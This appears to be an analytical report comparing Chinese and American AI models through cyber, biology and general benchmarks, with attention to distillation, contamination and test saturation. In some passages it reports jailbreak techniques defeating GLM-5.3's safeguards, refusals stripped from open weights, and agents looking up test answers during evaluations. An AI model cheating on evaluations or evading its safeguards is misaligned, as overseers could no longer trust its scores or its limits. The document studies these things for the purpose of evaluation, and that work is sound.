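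Which country a model is assigned to can also change the result. Epoch lists Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, under both the United States and the United Kingdom in its older data, but only under the United States in its newer data. If Epoch had credited Gemini 3 Pro to Britain, China's lag behind the United States on 18 May 2026 would have been 159 days instead of 182.

### How much of the progress is China's own?

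Distillation raises a harder problem of attribution, because a Chinese model trained on the outputs of American models owes some of its score to American work. The best-known estimate of this effect, which ChinaTalk summarises, comes from the Institute for Progress. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power, the institute calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, based partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model.

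Subtracting 6.5 from 13 leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measures. If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, a fourfold advantage produces half the lead that a 16-fold advantage does. Distillation would then be worth as much to Chinese companies as quadrupling their computing power.

The close match shouldn't inspire too much confidence. ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce, and an error of two months in either number would still give a lag within Epoch's range of 4 to 14 months. Chinese companies might also get more out of each chip through better methods. ChinaTalk doubts this because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and good ideas also spread to American competitors. That argument is reasonable for the long run, but it doesn't rule out a temporary Chinese advantage in efficiency.

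ChinaTalk argues that the institute's figure is, if anything, too low, because distillation is only one way that followers benefit. A company that waits a few months can also buy the same training data for less, copy techniques that others have shown to work, or use stolen secrets. Counting all of these, the newsletter estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had no American work to draw on.

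Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware, which doesn't give their reasons. Much of the evidence against them comes from Anthropic, a competitor. In February it disclosed about 16 million exchanges with its models that it attributed to Chinese distillation campaigns, and ChinaTalk cites a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba in September. These figures measure the scale of the copying but not how much it improved any model. Some Chinese experts acknowledge a related weakness. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said in China Daily that the country needs more breakthroughs of its own instead of improvements to existing approaches.

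If the institute is right, the lag is a poor predictor of what would happen if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk points out that if those companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would also lose about six months of models to learn from. The gap might therefore hardly change, even though a six-month lead suggests that China would catch up during the pause.

American companies' new defences against distillation may show how much it helps Chinese developers. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by six months and the defences hold, the lag should grow towards a year over the next few Chinese releases. If it stays near six months, that would suggest either that Chinese companies had found a way around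 the defences or that they had depended on American models less than the institute believes. ChinaTalk expects the defences to be weakest in programming, because customers can still see an agent's actions when its reasoning is hidden, and a developer can check copied code by running it.

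## Tests of cyber and biological capability

A security official can't judge from an overall capability score whether a model could break into a hospital's network, because much of the score comes from work such as mathematics. The American executive order of June 2026 bases its legal threshold on cyber ability alone. The British institute measures cyber separately for its own reason. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones as time to prepare. Defenders can use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

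### What the cyber tests measure

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of capture-the-flag puzzles and gives no credit for partial solutions. In July, according to CAISI, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the puzzles, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 48%, and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. These figures don't show how far a model got on the puzzles it failed, or whether it could string several successes together.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's engine for running web pages' code. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable software and the patch that later fixed it, so the test measures how well it can turn a known flaw into an attack, not whether it can find one. A grading program gives credit for partial progress, awarding up to 16 flags across five stages: reaching the faulty code, triggering the fault, gaining limited control inside V8's protective compartment, escaping the compartment,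 and running code of the model's choice. CAISI reports the share of available flags that a model earns.

Five of the 16 flags are for reaching the faulty code and triggering the fault, so a model that did only these two things for every flaw would score about 31% without producing a working attack.

Many earlier tests do not measure what a model can do beyond crashing faulty software. Lee and Brumley's examples include CyberGym, in which a model succeeds mainly by causing a crash. Whether a test goes further matters for comparing countries. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym in August, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench.

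UK AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, tests whether a model can sustain a long operation. The model starts with access to a mock company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, ending with the theft of protected data. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the steps into nine milestones and describes runs of up to 100 million tokens. The steps mostly have to be done in order, so a model that gets stuck on one usually goes no further. The trade site TechInformed points out that later steps take more actions and specialist knowledge, so a model at step 16 has done less than half the work.

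### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes published a joint test of it a week later, before its weights were available. The table's figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except for the American average on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's zero at the highest stage, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

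| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model reached the highest stage | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | Not stated | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two, in earlier tests |

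Kimi K3 never produced a complete attack on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google has hardened for years. It did once take over the simulated company in The Last Ones, which UK AISI deliberately built with a way through. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

One success in ten attempts is a very imprecise measurement, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even a 10% rate could be useful to an attacker, because ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. In a real network, though, the first failures might alert the defenders.

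The institutes called the assessment preliminary and listed its limits. They used a small set of benchmarks, and could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Its combined cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than other models'. The institutes tested the American models without their system-level safeguards, as in CAISI's other capability tests.

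Another weakness is that the institutes didn't name the American models, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The 76% average probably includes models stronger than Mythos Preview, whose 57% was the highest ExploitBench score in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier. Without names or release dates, readers can't convert the gap into months.

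The size of the gap depends heavily on which American model is compared with Kimi K3. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report, only nine points above Kimi K3, and the two models have similar overall scores on Epoch's index. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between the two documents, but it suggests that much of the 44-point gap reflects very recent American progress.

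The Decoder offers another explanation for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on such outputs would learn programming and general knowledge but little about attacks. This is plausible, but K3's shortfall is smaller when it is compared with GPT-5.5. Developers can also train cyber skills directly, as Z.ai did by letting GLM-5.3 practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

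### Different lags for different abilities

By contrast, GLM-5.2's lag is two months shorter in CAISI's cyber tests than overall. The lag also varies between cyber tests in UK AISI's results.

| Model | Test | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
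| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The narrow tasks are 70 separate problems, ranging from some a data analyst might solve to some that require a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each problem. UK AISI used these tasks and the simulated networks to estimate that leading open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

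The longer lag on The Last Ones is consistent with an independent result from Irregular, an AI security company. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 overall but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, often completing the early stages but not the full attack. UK AISI treats its simulation results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has fewer simulations. UK AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

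A model can trail by only a few months and still score much lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, yet it solved fewer than half as many CTF-Archive challenges as GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. The four-to-seven-month estimate compares Chinese models with American models released before these two. UK AISI warned that it was not predicting whether open-weight models would match them as quickly.

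GLM-5.3, released in August, provides some evidence that they might. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the result puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind Mythos Preview. But Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview reached the highest stage on 18 of the 41 flaws when it had three attempts at each. At the success rate in Anthropic's runs, it would reach that stage on at most about 17 flaws on average, and on fewer if it ever succeeded more than once on the same flaw. The two groups' test conditions probably differed, and Anthropic's may have understated Mythos Preview's advantage over GLM-5.3.

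Other estimates of GLM-5.3's cyber lag disagree. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites NIST for a lag of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's separate cyber index, the same range as for GLM-5.2.

### From simulated networks to real ones

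The Last Ones, a test by UK AISI, has no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that tries everything without hiding its activity may do well there but be shut out of a real network within minutes. The score could also understate the danger, because the test measures the model working alone, and a skilled criminal could help it past the step where it stalls. The result doesn't show which of these errors is larger.

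Some tests come closer to real conditions. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment by Epoch in which GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that hadn't yet reached users. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. However, the researchers ran everything offline and couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

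Evidence from actual attacks suggests that ability alone doesn't determine which models hackers use. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The report doesn't name the version. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on both of UK AISI's tests, but it is much cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run of The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. Attackers may prefer a mediocre model that they can download and run thousands of times.

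### A laboratory trial in biology

Predicting harm from test scores is harder in biology, because a person has to do the physical work. AI models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, and officials worry that the models could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help beginners in a real laboratory.

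Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together used a harmless virus to model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

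Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, so the trial found no sign that the models helped beginners finish. The AI group did better on some parts, such as growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the others, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

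So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners in 2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

It also gives reasons why written tests might mislead. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and beginners couldn't always recognise the mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does. An expert using the same models might have gained more. The models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

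CAISI's work on Chinese models includes nothing comparable. The biology test in its report on GLM-5.2 measures whether the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A model that gave detailed but useless instructions would therefore look as dangerous as one that gave good ones. CAISI's cyber lag can't substitute for a biology measure, because a model's hacking ability is weak evidence of its ability in laboratory work.

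### What safeguards permit

CAISI's biology test measures safeguards, which are separate from capability. A very capable model may refuse every dangerous request that a weaker one would answer. CAISI therefore supplemented its capability tests by running American models with their filters on, to measure what the public could get them to do.

A model's refusals can depend on how a request is presented. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber questions, but it never refused to continue on the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI used to test for refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment.

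Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and never succeeded against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so an independent replication would be useful. There is no dispute, however, that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can often remove its trained refusals. Anthropic's researchers did this with a copy of GLM-5.3, which still performed most of its normal tasks.

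Anyone with enough hardware can now run Kimi K3, so its 32% on ExploitBench may matter more to a government worried about ordinary criminals than the 76% scored by the unfiltered American models.

Some Chinese developers have begun to weaken their models' cyber abilities before release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent did this with Hy4, which it released in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. A low cyber score for either model would apply only to the released version, and its developer may have a more capable one in-house.

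## Contamination, selective reporting and tuning to the test

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI placed the same model near GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two chose different tests, and DeepSeek doesn't seem to have misreported anything, since CAISI reproduced its result on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

CAISI's scores show where the disagreement arises if V4 Pro is set beside Opus 4.6, one of the models DeepSeek claimed to match.

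| Test | Tasks | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Public | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| Three mathematics tests (average) | Public | 94% | 96% | +3 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 46% | 32% (estimated) | −14 |
| PortBench | Hidden | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 63% | 46% | −17 |

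On the six tests in the first four rows, V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%, so DeepSeek's claim holds. On the last three, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. DeepSeek's report included none of those three, and it couldn't have included PortBench, because CAISI keeps the tasks private.

V4 Pro may be weak at hacking, rewriting programs and visual puzzles. Or the public tests may overstate its ability, because their answers have leaked or because DeepSeek trained for tests of that kind. V4 Pro did poorly on CTF-Archive-Diamond even though that test is public, which suggests that real weakness explains at least part of the gap.

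Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, saying its coding ability fell between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, the model trailed even the older Opus 4.6, by 4 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 18 on PortBench.

### Test answers in the training data

Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that a popular test can lose its value even without contamination, because researchers keep the training methods that raise scores on it and drop the others.

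*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some models recited test questions. The study used base models, which have finished their main training on text but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the right answers, and reproduced a typing error from the original.

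The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it along with the reference answer. ERNIE did this for 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80% of the school maths test GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a sister model of V4 Pro, did it for 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA. This is some evidence that leaked questions didn't inflate DeepSeek's GPQA score, but it isn't conclusive. Seeing a question in training can raise a model's score even if the model can't reproduce it, and DeepSeek could have added test questions in later training.

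When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek's fell from 78.0 to 76.5. I don't think ERNIE's drop measures how much the leak raised its score. The study's figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K questions it hadn't recited, against 92% of those it had. Either it had also learned the other questions in training, or most of its ability is real.

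All four models in that comparison are Chinese, but American models have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from public code that many companies use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. In one case Gemini did so when given only the task's ID.

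OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI chose these tasks because models struggled with them, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

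Contamination gives a model a larger advantage on the flawed tests. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, a good model that has never seen the task will probably fail, while a model that has memorised the fix will pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

If the 82 flawed tasks could be solved only by memorising their fixes, a model that hadn't memorised any would score at most about 84%. In CAISI's July results, both Opus 4.8 (87%) and Mythos Preview (90%) exceeded that. Their scores are a reason to give the test less weight, though they don't prove that either model had memorised fixes. A model may guess the right name, and CAISI's description suggests that it gives partial credit. CAISI kept using the test after OpenAI had stopped reporting it.

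*Benchleaking* also reports signs of leaked answers in a finished model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, agents carry out tasks at a command line, and hidden tests check the results. On 9 of 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in the hidden tests, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1. In the study's main example, the task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges in the hidden test. This is weak evidence, because a model could have learned those ranges from a harmony textbook. The rise from one task to nine is stronger evidence, though an automatic judge did the counting.

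Agents with internet access can also look up answers during a test, as some did in CAISI's older runs of Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, count six successful cases, all by OpenAI models, though their search may have missed some. They point out that agents can look up answers even when the test is newer than the model.

### Publishing the favourable results

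A developer can give a misleading impression with accurate scores by choosing which tests to report. The blogger scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with Kimi K3 in July 2026 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* K3 beat Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them, and OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking, biology or advanced mathematics. On Epoch's FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

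Moonshot did report some defeats, since K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests. But the size of the measured gap depends heavily on the mix of tests. By scaling01's calculations, K3 was about one and a half months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives most weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, and about five months behind on Epoch's.

People who cite benchmarks can be selective too. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of a 3% American lead in October 2026 appears to come from a single leaderboard, LiveBench. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives LiveBench scores of 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is 2.8% lower. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. Four days later China Daily reported the 3% as the gap between the two countries' top models.

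### Entering many versions

If a leaderboard allows it, a company can enter several versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on the voting site Arena, in a study of data on two million votes up to April 2025. Arena let a few companies test versions privately and withdraw the weaker ones, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on Arena and had complained about how rarely the site showed them.

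The researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was chance. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059.

Entering more copies makes a lucky score more likely. If the margin of 20 points is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. By comparison, the apparent American lead on Arena in March 2026 was 39 points. More votes after release would correct a lucky score, but a company that had picked the version Arena's voters liked best would keep that advantage. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a larger gain, but their figures conflict. They report about 100 points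 from ten versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

The main beneficiaries named are Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, all American companies. If the practices of early 2025 distorted Arena's rankings at all, they would therefore have overstated the American lead.

### Training for the format

A company can also train a model on questions like those in a test without using the test itself. Arena's users supply such questions, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of them, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. They also trained versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained with none won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track Arena's rankings, while the version with 70% Arena data in its training mix won 49.9%. The added data improved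 results on other tasks only a little, so the model had mostly learned to do well on Arena in particular.

Programming tests show a similar effect. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and changes the requirements or the starting code. *Benchleaking* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder. The paper tested no American models, so the result doesn't show that Chinese developers train for tests more than others do.

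### Detecting an inflated score

A developer can search its own training data for test questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests checking for shared eight-word sequences and treating a question as suspicious if more than 80% of its sequences appear in the training data. A 27-word question contains 20 such sequences, so finding 17 of them would be suspicious. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a small model, reports a search for five-word sequences and a comparison of meanings to catch rewritten questions. Matching words alone would miss an English question translated into Chinese.

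Some test makers put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in their files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the file. The check fails if someone copies the questions without the canary.

Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model itself. One method checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the test's exact wording. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which this signal was weak for modern models. Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, the kind governments now compare. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, can conceal earlier contamination. It also found that training an advanced reasoning model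 on worked solutions to the test left little trace.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new tasks is often more informative, because a model can't have memorised tasks written after its training ended. Suppose two models both score 80% on old tasks, but on new ones the first scores 75% and the second 60%. Harder tasks could explain the first model's 5-point drop, but the second model's drop is 15 points larger, and that difference would need another explanation. Contamination is the obvious one, though the second model may just be worse at whatever the new tasks emphasise.

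Newly written tasks reduce contamination for a while. Epoch AI says that DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the projects concerned, which keeps them out of the code that companies collect for training. New tests can also introduce new errors. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, but Datacurve, which makes the rival DeepSWE, found that SWE-bench Pro's grading passed 8% of wrong solutions and failed 25% of correct ones.

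Keeping the tasks secret gives the strongest protection. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a new NIST evaluation programme in which outside groups supply datasets that have never been public, and developers submit their models to be tested on them. The questions therefore don't have to pass through the developers' servers.

### Secret tests and sceptical rivals

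A secret test is hard to game, but a rival government can't check that its tasks are fair or its answers right. This is a serious drawback, since errors in FrontierMath's private problems went unnoticed for a long time.

Part of this objection applies to CAISI's eight-month estimate. Two of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst are closed to outsiders, and CAISI wrote one of them. V4 Pro's score on the third is an estimate from an unstated number of tasks. CAISI calls both closed tests uncontaminated, although third parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and any leak through cloud services would favour American models.

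GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro rests partly on public evidence. CAISI's May report lists only PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set as held out, and its July report describes the cyber test as public. V4 Pro trails by the most, 39 points, on the cyber test. If we exclude the two held-out tests and weight the four remaining domains equally, GPT-5.5's average lead falls from 20 points to 13. If we also exclude the cyber test, it falls to 5.

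Much therefore depends on V4 Pro's estimated score of 32% in cyber, which a Chinese laboratory could check by running the model on all 285 challenges. If V4 Pro scored much higher, DeepSeek's account of its own model would look more plausible.

V4 Pro was also more than six months behind on UK AISI's simulated network attack and Epoch's index. Beijing might distrust an allied government's tests, but it can run public ones itself. On ExploitBench, which is public, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models.

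CAISI advises evaluators to publish a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest hidden. A suspicious government would want to choose the sample itself, since CAISI could pick the fairest tasks. CAISI could also publish PortBench's tasks once it stops using them. Outsiders could then check old results, and developers would gain nothing by training on the tasks.

### High scores and low scores

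These safeguards are designed for developers who want high scores, as most do. A high score brings prestige and customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI are promoting their models' abilities as they prepare to sell shares to the public. But a legal limit on capability gives developers a reason to score low.

A developer could sensibly want a high programming score and a low hacking score for the same model. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's programming results but published none for hacking, and Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 also had no hacking tests. Neither omission proves a motive.

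## Saturation and the replacement of tests

As models improve, they solve nearly all of a test's tasks, and the scores of strong and weaker models bunch together near 100%. This saturation happens even if the test is secret and developers are honest. A saturated test still shows that a model is good, but no longer shows how far it is ahead of another.

### What an easy question is worth

Item response theory (IRT), the method behind CAISI's points, puts a number on this loss. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task, the information that one attempt gives about its ability is:

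*p*(1 − *p*)

In the one-parameter model, the chance of success, *p*, rises with ability at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is also *p*(1 − *p*). Statisticians define information as the square of that rate divided by the variance, which is again *p*(1 − *p*). Information is therefore 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.03 at 97%. An evaluator needs more than eight questions with a 97% success rate to learn as much about ability as from one with a 50% success rate.

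The standard error of a model's estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information. On a 30-question test, it is about 63 CAISI points for a model that gets half the questions right and 186 points for one that gets 97% right. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May was 460 points.

All five models in CAISI's July table scored between 95% and 100% on each of the three mathematics tests. The tests have 143 questions in total, but at a 97% success rate they give no more information than about 17 questions that a model has an even chance of solving. The rankings therefore look random. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the top score on four of the six other tests but came last on SMT 2025, behind both Chinese models, with 95.0% (±3.5). On PUMaC 2024, every model missed about two of the 55 questions. If they all missed the same two, a wrong answer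 key would explain the misses as well as a lack of ability would.

In May, mathematics carried a fifth of the weight in CAISI's overall score. In a plain average, a saturated domain makes the countries look closer. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 20 percentage points with mathematics included and by 24 without it. In the IRT fit, a domain's influence depends on its weight multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. At GPT-5.5's scores, mathematics supplies about 2% of the information instead of 20%, so a real lead in mathematics by either country would hardly affect the result. Such a lead may well exist, since Kimi K3 trailed a seven-month-old American model on the much harder FrontierMath.

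CAISI could have replaced these tests sooner. The firm Artificial Analysis removed AIME 2025 from its index in January 2026, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In July, CAISI was still using a mock version of that contest but had already dropped ARC-AGI-2, a more informative test.

### How long a hard test lasts

The best score on ARC-AGI-2, the visual puzzles, was 3% in May 2025. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model of that name scored 90.4% in July 2026. By September, the best score was 95%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, scores rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though these two figures are not fully comparable because Epoch corrected the problem set in between.

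The useful life of each test was shorter than these dates suggest. Assuming ability rose steadily along the S-shaped curve, the best model took about 11 months to go from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and about nine months on FrontierMath Tier 4. Comparing countries works best while both countries' leading models score in that range. With China six months behind, that leaves about five months on ARC-AGI-2 and three on FrontierMath Tier 4.

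Once the leading models approach a benchmark's maximum score, the gap in percentage points closes even if China remains exactly six months behind, so China will eventually appear to catch up on any single benchmark.

Test makers respond to saturation by writing harder versions. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, so only ARC-AGI-3, the newest, still left it much room to improve. By September, GPT-6 Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 too, at least in the harness with OpenAI's memory features.

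### Measuring in hours

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, uses a scale with no maximum score. The group times skilled people on a range of tasks, then records which tasks a model completes. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to this decline. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model can work for two hours.

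Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but measuring in hours still requires tasks that the model fails. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set has too few long tasks.

The estimate deteriorates quickly. Suppose, for example, that the longest tasks take people 16 hours and each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success. The horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by the model's odds on those longest tasks.

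| Successes on ten 16-hour tasks | Odds | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 16 hours |
| 7 | 2.3 | 37 hours |
| 8 | 4 | 64 hours |
| 9 | 9 | 144 hours |
| 10 | No finite value | No upper limit |

Increasing the number of successes from eight to nine more than doubles the time horizon. The additional hours come from extending the curve beyond the longest task, where there are no test results.

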